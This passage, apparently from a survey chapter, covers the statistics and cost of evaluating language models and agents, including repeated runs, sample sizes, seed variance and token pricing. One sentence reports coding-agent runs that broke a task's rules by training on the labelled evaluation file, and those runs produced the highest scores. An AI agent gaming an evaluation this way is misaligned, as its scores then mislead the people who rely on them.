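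The rule applies to an average of scores, and other statistics can behave differently. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a measure for language model graders. Part of the noise in this measure falls with the square of the number of calls per item. Repeats therefore reduce that part even when the total number of calls is fixed, so the best number of calls per item can be more than one even when items are free.

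Repeated runs also help show how precise a score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and the aim is to estimate the average of all 4,400 results. If a model always gets the same result on a given task, one run per task gives exactly the right average. But the evaluator can't tell from single runs that the results never vary, and so must report an interval wide enough to allow for different results in the other four runs.

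Cheng and colleagues run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. When every task gives consistent results and the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, the interval's width is inversely proportional to the number of tasks instead of its square root. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this design gave narrower intervals than a random choice of 1,100 of the 4,400 runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. Part of the gain probably comes from covering every task, since a random choice of runs would miss about 24% of them. The intervals cover only the planned runs on these tasks, so they don't contradict the advice to prefer new questions when the claim is about such tasks in general.

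### Giving some questions more answers

So far every question has had the same number of answers. A question that the model always gets right needs only one, while a question with a 50% success rate has the most prediction noise. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for basing evaluations on a theory of capability, proposes Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling. It gives question i a share of the budget in proportion to σ_i, the standard deviation of the model's scores on that question:

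$$m_i = \frac{\sigma_i B}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where B is the total number of answers and m_i the number for question i. If the model's results never vary on half of the questions and vary equally on the other half, moving nearly all repeats to the second half cuts the prediction variance by almost 50%. The data variance stays the same.

The evaluator has to estimate each σ_i from a small pilot, which can introduce bias. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly gets all three pilot answers right 73% of the time. The estimated σ_i is then zero, so the question gets no more answers and keeps a score of 100%. If the question gets seven more answers whenever the pilot includes a failure, its average score over many repetitions is about 95% instead of 90%. Scores on hard questions are biased downward for the same reason. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using the pilot only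 to set the number of later answers and calculating the score from those answers alone, with at least one for every question.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from AISI, takes a more gradual approach. Its software updates a Bayesian model as results arrive and stops sampling where the estimates are precise. It samples more cautiously when measured performance is close to zero, because a rare success matters most there. In an example with 200 questions and ten answers to each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned answers across nine settings, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. At 97%, about 60 of the 2,000 answers would remain, fewer than one per question. Savings that large are plausible for a coarse conclusion about one model, but detecting a small difference between two models takes far more answers.

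### Many models, many comparisons

The sample-size formula covers one planned comparison. Comparing every pair of nine models takes 36 tests, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each from 0.05 to 0.05/36 ≈ 0.0014. This raises z_{α/2} from 1.96 to 3.20. The sum of the z values rises from 2.80 to 4.04 and its square from 7.85 to 16.3, so the evaluator needs about 2.1 times as many questions to keep 80% power for each pair. Miller's first example would need about 1,510 questions instead of 727. With 500 questions, 50% accuracy and one answer per question, the smallest detectable effect rises from 6.3 points to 9.0.

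A smaller set of comparisons needs a smaller correction. Comparing one new model with eight older ones takes about 1.6 times as many questions as a single comparison. The smaller correction doesn't apply to the eight gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard, because the results determine which models are neighbours. Chandrahas therefore corrected for all 36 pairs in his MMLU analysis, even though he reported only the eight gaps.

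He used Holm's method, which is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The smallest gap in his analysis was 0.8 points, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under Wang's rule of thumb, a paired test on MMLU's 14,042 questions could detect a true gap of about 0.7 points between models of that accuracy. A Bonferroni correction for 36 pairs raises the detectable gap to about 1.0 points.

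Tests that rely on random shuffling also need more shuffles when p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. The smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can produce is 1/501. A Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons raises this to 0.07, so no gap of any size could be significant at the 0.05 level. A few thousand shuffles solve the problem and take almost no extra computation.

### Exaggerated differences

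When power is low, the differences that reach significance are misleading. With 500 questions, 50% accuracy and one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 2.24 points, so only observed gaps above 4.4 points are significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant result either overstates it at least twofold or has the wrong sign. The table is calculated from the normal distribution.

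| True gap (points) | Power | Average size of significant gaps (points) | Significant gaps that favour the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 5.5 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 43% | 6.0 | Under 0.1% |
| 6.3 | 80% | 7.0 | Almost none |

When power is low, the average statistically significant gap hardly depends on the true gap. A published lead of 5.5 points on such a benchmark could come from a true lead of 1 point or 4. At 80% power, the average significant gap exaggerates the true gap by only about 12%.

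If researchers publish mainly significant improvements, the literature will contain the exaggerated values, and anyone who plans a follow-up around them will use too few questions. A true gap of 2 points takes about 4,900 questions to detect with 80% power, but a researcher who expects the published 5.5 points would plan for only 650. The follow-up would then probably find no significant difference, even though the original model was better. It is safer to set δ to the smallest difference that would matter for the decision.

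### Estimating the inputs

For a plan with one answer per question, the evaluator needs only the total paired variance. If a leaderboard publishes results for each question, the evaluator can calculate this variance for two earlier models as the share of questions on which they disagree, minus the square of the gap between their scores. Two models that disagree on 20% of questions and have nearly equal scores have a paired variance of 0.20, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 questions. Disagreement rates vary between pairs of models, so it is worth calculating the variance for several pairs and planning for one of the higher values. When only overall scores are public, p(1 − p) is a reasonable substitute.

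A plan with repeated answers needs separate values for ω² and σ², and therefore a pilot or published data with at least two answers per question. Suppose that two models answer 50 pilot questions three times each. The variance among the three answers, calculated with K − 1 in the denominator and averaged over the questions, is 0.12 for A and 0.10 for B. The difference between the two models' average scores on a question has a variance of 0.16 across the 50 questions. Some of that is leftover prediction noise, so

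$$\hat\omega^2 = 0.16 - \frac{0.12 + 0.10}{3} = 0.087$$

To detect 5 points with one answer per question, the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.087 + 0.22) / 0.05² ≈ 963 questions. Three answers per question reduce this to 503, and four to 445. On a benchmark with 500 questions, four answers per question are enough and three are slightly too few.

A 50-question pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many questions are needed. If two models disagree on 25% of all questions, the observed rate in the pilot will usually fall between 13% and 37%, and the calculated number of questions varies almost threefold over that range. Zhou and colleagues recommend pilots of two or three runs, but in their data, such pilots on half of the problems poorly predicted how much further repetition would help on the other half. For the median model, unlimited repeats would remove an excess variance equal to 0.34 of the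 data variance, and the pilots' estimates of this figure were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Most of that error came from the small number of problems, and the error was still 0.16 when all five runs were used on both halves.

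## Repeated agent runs and training seeds

Each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it, so a chance difference early in a run can change everything that follows. To measure how much this affects scores, an evaluator runs the same agent through the whole benchmark several times. K full runs give K attempts at each task, so the formulas for repeated answers also apply to agents. Testing a claim about a training method requires repeating the training itself, because the same method produces a different model each time.

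### Ten full runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 agent runs in total. The configurations combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. One scaffold, nano-agent, is their own minimal design. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers trained the model with it. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between full runs, both in points.

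| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

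Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. That range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. Across the 12 configurations, the standard deviation had a median of 1.5 points and ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. Ten runs give only an imprecise estimate, however, and the 12 values vary about as much as they would by chance if every configuration had the same true standard deviation of about 1.4. Planning a study around the 0.7 would therefore be unwise.

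Temperature 0 clearly didn't remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues add that it sometimes increased the variation, but the evidence for that is weak. Even the largest relative increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, is not statistically significant with ten runs per setting.

Lowering the temperature to 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures. The scaffold had an even larger effect on Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The scaffolds differ in many ways; for example, one allows 500 tool calls per run and the other allows 100. If two developers test their models in different scaffolds, the scaffolds alone could produce a gap many times larger than the run-to-run noise, and repeated runs would not reduce that gap.

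### How two runs diverge

One task concerns Django, a Python web framework. The agent has to change Django's Paginator class, which divides a list into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two attempts by Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at temperature 0.

Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning and diverged at token 94. In the first, the agent wrote that it would search for the Paginator class, then guessed the file's location and searched only that file. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new method in a place that caused a syntax error, and it failed the task. In the second, the agent wrote that it would check the Django source code, then searched the whole directory. It read more of the surrounding code, found the right place for the method and passed.

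For all three models, pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the first differing token was typically the 5th at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd, respectively.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect the variance to grow as tasks get longer, because early differences can build up over more steps. But if tasks are pass-or-fail and their results are independent, the standard deviation of a full-run score can't exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average score and n is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, this limit is at most 2.2 points, however long the runs are. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature, the limit is 2.1 points and the measured standard deviation was 1.5, so prediction noise already made up about half of the variance of a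 single run.

### How many full runs a comparison needs

Let σ now stand for the standard deviation of a full-run score. An agent's average over K full runs has a standard error of σ/√K, and the difference between two agents with the same σ has a standard error of σ√(2/K). To detect a true difference of δ, the evaluator needs δ to be at least z_{α/2} + z_β of these standard errors, which gives

$$K = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

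If the standard deviation σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate takes nine full runs per agent (2 × 7.85 × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8, rounded up). Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of full runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured.

| True difference (points) | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
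|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a 2-point difference at the median σ, raising the power to 95% increases the number needed from 9 to 15, and lowering the significance level to 1% instead increases it from 9 to 14.

The formula assumes that σ is known. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few full-run scores, the uncertainty in σ raises the threshold for significance. Two runs per agent would then detect a 5-point difference less than half the time, instead of the 80% listed in the table. Estimating the noise from the results on each task, as described earlier, largely avoids this problem.

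More seriously, the formula leaves out data noise, so it supports only a claim about these 500 tasks. Data noise adds error to any claim about similar tasks in general, and repeated runs don't reduce that error.

Wang's ratios of data noise to prediction noise give a rough idea of how large the data noise is. The ratio is about a sixth for two training runs from the same checkpoint, and typically less than half for different models on MATH500. With σ = 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a prediction noise of 2.1 points, so the data noise would be 0.35 points at a ratio of one sixth and 1.06 points at a ratio of one half. The next table gives the smallest detectable difference, in points, if these ratios hold for coding agents with this σ.

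| Full runs per agent | These 500 tasks only | Similar tasks, closely related models | Similar tasks, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

For closely related models, the two claims need almost the same evidence up to about nine runs. For different models, most of the benefit comes from the first five runs, and increasing the number from nine to 36 reduces the detectable difference only from 3.6 to 3.1 points.

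### Success in at least one attempt, or in all of them

An agent that always solves the same third of the tasks has the same expected score on single attempts as one that has a one-in-three chance on every task. Pass@k and pass^k distinguish the two by using k attempts at each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. Pass@k comes from early work on code generation, and pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and talk with users.

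An evaluator could estimate both by making exactly k attempts at each task, but it is more precise to make m attempts, with m larger than k, and average over every possible choice of k from among them. If c_i of the m attempts at task i succeeded, then $\binom{m-c_i}{k}$ of the $\binom{m}{k}$ choices contain only failures and $\binom{c_i}{k}$ contain only successes. Over n tasks, the estimates are therefore

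$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{m-c_i}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{c_i}{k}, \qquad C = \binom{m}{k}$$

Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 21 contain no success, so the task contributes 1 − 21/252 = 0.92 to pass@5. It contributes 0 to pass^5, because no choice of five contains only successes. A simpler estimate of pass@5 would treat the observed 30% as the true success rate and give 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, which is too low on average. With k = 1, both measures equal the average score.

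DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Five attempts at a task would therefore all fail 47.1% of the time, all succeed 15.5% of the time and give mixed results the other 37%. If the agent's chance of success were 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

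In the paper's results section, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The introduction gives this figure as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 differ by 37.4 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one, but the two don't form a confidence interval. More data would make each estimate more precise without narrowing the gap between them. A high pass@5 helps a user only if they can tell which of the five attempts worked. An evaluator can tell from the benchmark's hidden tests, but a developer with a new bug may have no such test. Pass^k matters more for someone who wants to leave an agent to work unsupervised.

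### Repeats of reasoning strategies and of a single task

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, measured similar variation in systems that mostly answer questions rather than fix code. They tested one small model with ten reasoning strategies, such as sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote, and 12 models with a plain prompt. They ran each combination 30 times on six benchmarks.

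On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the leading strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of the comparisons between single runs. In a similar comparison of models, the leader won 88% of the time. These percentages can be used to estimate how many runs are needed to establish each ranking. If the scores are normally distributed, a 77% win rate means the true gap is 0.74 standard deviations of the difference between two single runs. Detecting that gap on the same questions with 80% power takes 7.85 / 0.74² ≈ 15 runs of each strategy. For the two models, six runs each would be enough.

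Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of individual results among its sources. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1%. About a quarter remained after they adjusted for the benchmark, the system, the question, how the system does on that question, and the number of tokens. They describe this quarter as unexplained, but it would include prediction noise on individual questions. The small whole-run share suggests that luck is mostly independent from question to question, which is required for estimating prediction noise from question-level results.

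Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that repeating the same configuration accounted for a much larger share of the variance in outcomes, about 54%. They collected more than 18,000 runs of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, varying the agent's information, time limit, model and other settings. Such shares depend on what else varies in a study, so with a wider range of models or tasks, repetition would account for a smaller share even if the noise stayed the same.

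A team that uses an agent for one job doesn't benefit from averaging over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case by asking agents to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. They scored each improved program on a million flights that no agent had seen, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

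The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. When three runs of one pairing were compared with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each, compared with nine for a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, where much of the random variation on individual tasks averages out.

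A clearly established average difference can still predict the result of a single run poorly. Switching the same three agents to a larger model from one of the two families raised the average AUC by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but a single run with the smaller model still beat a single run with the larger one 28% of the time.

Picking the best of several attempts is easier than ranking agents, but the attempt with the highest score may have broken the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest scores. After Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs, the best of three attempts typically scored 0.0081 above a single attempt. When tested on flights from a later year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program.

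### Memory, time limits and other infrastructure

An agent can fail a task because the computer it works on runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much this affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Their system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short excesses.

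They then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher without a limit than with strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference. Up to about three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

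In one task, an agent has to fit a statistical model. Under a strict memory limit, some language models run out of memory before writing any code because they first install a large set of data-science packages. Others stay within the limit by writing the calculation with Python's standard library. The limit can therefore change the ranking of two models as well as their scores, even if both run on the same machine.

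The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points, with ten attempts at each of 227 tasks. Anthropic saw effects in the same direction with several Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure this.

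Repeating runs averages out luck but not the effect of a resource limit, which applies to every run on the same system. If an evaluator repeats the benchmark ten times under a strict limit, the average estimates the score under that limit. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless both models ran under documented and matching conditions. That threshold is a judgement based mainly on one benchmark, where scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource limits. An evaluator still has to calculate a standard error for the number of tasks and runs.

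Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, one that the task is guaranteed and one at which the system stops it, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Because they changed the resources and removed eight tasks, a model needs new runs before its score can be compared with others on the new version.

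Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks a score covers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes repairing unreliable tasks and graders before running its evaluations. It takes competitors' scores from official announcements or leaderboards, so the scores it compares may not come from quite the same test.

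### Repeating the training

Suppose researchers develop a new training method, train one model with it and run that model on a benchmark 100 times. They will know that model's score very precisely, but they won't know whether a second model trained with the same method and a different seed would do as well.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores of models from the same method on a fixed benchmark. If the researchers train S models with each of two methods and give each model K full runs, the difference between the methods has a standard error of

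$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{S}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)}$$

With τ = 4 points, σ = 1.5 points and three models per method, one full run of each model gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Ten full runs of each reduce it only to 3.3, while training six models per method and running each once reduces it to 2.5.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered the size of this variation only after they had trained existing models to reason in Greek and built five more sets of training data to improve accuracy. They then trained one Qwen model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, which controlled the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the data. The three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions.

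The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect on accuracy that they had measured during the project, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this value into the same formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use, with seeds in place of full runs, but they chose a power of 90% instead of 80%. The squared sum of z values is then (1.96 + 1.28)² ≈ 10.5 instead of 7.85. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, the number of seeds per method is

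$$S = \frac{2 \times 10.5 \times 4.4^2}{6.3^2} \approx 10.2$$

or 11 after rounding up. An effect of 3.2 points would take 40. At 80% power, the numbers fall to 8 and 30. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford even 11.

Three seeds give only a vague idea of how many are needed. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take from 3 to about 400 seeds per method. Narrowing this interval requires training more models, because question-level results can't reduce the uncertainty as they can for prediction noise.

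The calculation also assumes normally distributed scores, but the three scores look more like two successes and a partial failure. The weakest model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and it did much worse on logic. If some training runs fail in this way, three runs give only a rough estimate of how often, since the 95% Wilson interval for one failure in three is 6% to 79%.

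The noise that makes small gains unreliable also makes it hard to show that a change has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared a training set of about 15,600 examples, chosen for the structure of their reasoning, with a random set of the same size. The models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, from which Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that data selection does nothing. But with one model trained on each set and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points either side of the observed half point, so the result is also compatible with a useful gain from data selection.

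Two of their findings hold up better. Models with and without a second phase of training differed in accuracy by an average of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), an estimate based on 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair. The other finding concerns the language of the reasoning, which was the original purpose of the training. This effect is so large that few seeds are enough to show it. The untrained models never reasoned in Greek on the 1,000 questions, while the models trained from all three seeds almost always did.

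Variation between seeds can be small compared with the effects being measured. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models from scratch and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The standard deviation between repeated training runs was 0.0036, while the four helpful changes reduced the loss by 0.019 to 0.098 on average. These results don't show how much benchmark accuracy would vary, because the loss is averaged over more than 10 million tokens and changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark answer can flip from right to wrong.

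Sengupta also got more information from each training run by testing five changes together. He trained 16 balanced combinations of the changes with two seeds each. Every change was present in 16 of the 32 runs and absent in the other 16, so each run contributed to all five comparisons. Testing each change separately against a shared baseline, with 16 runs in every group, would have taken 96 runs. The combined design makes the results somewhat ambiguous, because the effect of each change is mixed with the joint effect of the other four.

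### Seed variation and statistical significance

For several years, researchers have judged benchmark scores against the variation between training seeds. Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured variation across seeds and checkpoints in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues proposed a signal-to-noise ratio. It compares the differences a benchmark is meant to detect with the random variation in its scores. If the ratio is low, the benchmark may not help developers choose between methods.

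Wang objects to treating seed variation as the standard for significance. One unlucky seed can make training fail completely, and the resulting model really is worse. A paired test would correctly find a significant difference between that model and one trained with another seed, even though the same method produced both. In his data, significant differences between seeds were more common than chance would predict on the question-answering benchmark NQ, and less common on HellaSwag.

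Seed variation also leaves out data noise, because every model answers the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit one method, that method could win with every seed and still be no better on another set of questions.

Wang's objection is correct, but a paired test of two models leaves out the variation between training seeds. It can establish that one released model is better than another, which is what a customer needs to know, but not that the method behind it is better. A claim about methods has to account for error from both seeds and questions. With three seeds per method and the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the seeds contribute a standard error of 3.6 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the noise in a paired comparison on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, which would raise the total to no more than 3.8. On a 30-problem mathematics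 contest, the same rule gives up to 9.1 points, so adding problems would help more than adding seeds.

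## What one evaluation costs

The sample-size formulas don't include the money an evaluator spends on each additional question, answer or run. One answer to a competition mathematics problem can cost two cents with one model and two dollars with another, and one attempt by an agent to replicate a research paper can cost $400. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

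### The cost formula

Testing one model on n questions with K answers each costs

$$C = nK\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + C_{\text{grading}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{machines}}$$

where T_in and T_out are the average numbers of input and output tokens per answer, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. The expression in brackets is the price of one answer, c_a in the earlier formula for dividing a budget. For several models, the evaluator adds up their separate costs.

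Suppose two reasoning models each answer 198 questions once. A question is 300 tokens long, an answer with its reasoning takes 8,000 tokens, and the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each answer costs $0.0006 for input and $0.08 for output, so the comparison costs about $32. If the models answered directly in 500 tokens, the comparison would cost $2.22.

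Tools include paid services such as web search. Machines include the servers on which agents work and any GPUs they need. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs pays by the hour instead of by the token.

Output prices vary more than a hundredfold between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives list prices for 24 September 2026 of $0.50 per million output tokens for Grok-4.1-Fast, $10 for GPT-4o, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $60 for OpenAI's older o1.

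### Hidden reasoning counts as output

Providers charge the output price for a model's reasoning tokens, even though they often hide the reasoning from the customer. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine benchmarks and recorded the bills. Gemini 3 Flash produced 208.7 million reasoning tokens, which at $3 per million accounted for $626 of its $643 bill. For GPT-5.2, reasoning accounted for $477 of $527.

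Reasoning models made testing more expensive in early 2025. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On seven benchmarks, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, produced about 5.5 million and cost $109. o1 produced eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o at six times the price per token. At $60 per million tokens, its output alone cost about $2,640. Artificial Analysis had spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 others, or roughly $30 each.

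Some evaluations were expensive even before reasoning models raised the cost of short benchmarks, which had been cheap. Running Stanford's HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning typically accounts for 94.7% of the cost of generated text. The share grows with the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next level up. The price per token usually stays the same, so a higher setting costs more only because the model generates more tokens.

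Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured the cost of running newer models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with each model at its default effort setting.

| Model | Correct answers | Average cost per answer | Most expensive answer | Cost of one pass through 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93% | $0.023 | $0.09 | $0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | $0.070 | $0.53 | $2.10 |
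| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | $0.216 | $1.99 | $6.47 |

Even the most expensive of these passes costs less than a lunch, so almost anyone can afford to run a model on a mathematics contest. But the cost varies widely from answer to answer. One of Fable 5's 30 answers accounted for 31% of its bill, and the 95% interval for its average cost per answer is $0.11 to $0.37. A test of 500 problems of similar difficulty could therefore cost from $56 to $184.

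Moon also tested Sonnet 5 with high effort requested explicitly. According to Anthropic's documentation, high effort is already the default, so this should have been equivalent to leaving effort unspecified. But the explicit request cost about 15% more per answer, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Recorded token counts are therefore a safer basis for a budget than documented settings.

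### A lower list price can mean a higher bill

The price per token poorly predicts the cost of an evaluation because models use very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Chen and colleagues compared each model's list price, the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens, with the actual cost of running it.

| Model | List price | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MMLU-Pro | All nine benchmarks |
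|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $0.46 | $5.35 | $4.84 | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $1.09 | $18.70 | $7.32 | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $11.30 | $176.50 | $219.50 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $7.68 | $136.50 | $44.40 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $0.75 | $8.11 | $7.84 | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $15.40 | $445.50 | $110.50 | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $9.15 | $253.50 | $35.10 | $527 |
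| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $18.40 | $380.60 | $74.00 | $768 |

The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). Gemini 3 Flash's list price is less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more overall and six times as much on MMLU-Pro.

Chen and colleagues show how this happens with one AIME problem about a lottery, which both models solved by the same method. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 tokens of reasoning and a 562-token answer, which cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's output tokens cost only $3 per million, but it wrote 11,749 tokens of reasoning and a 586-token answer, so its response cost 3.7 cents. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs without reasoning tokens, reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

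The largest reversal they report is a factor of 28, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but Haiku appears to have answered without extended reasoning. The sixfold gap with GPT-5.2 is a fairer example because both models reasoned.

The paper's second version adds agent tasks and replaces GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. In that version, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of comparisons. An agent's cost also depends on the number of steps it takes, and one model sometimes took ten times as many as another.

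Researchers with little money often choose open-weight models, but an evaluation can cost more than these models' low token prices suggest because they can use more tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions.

### Agents pay for their context again

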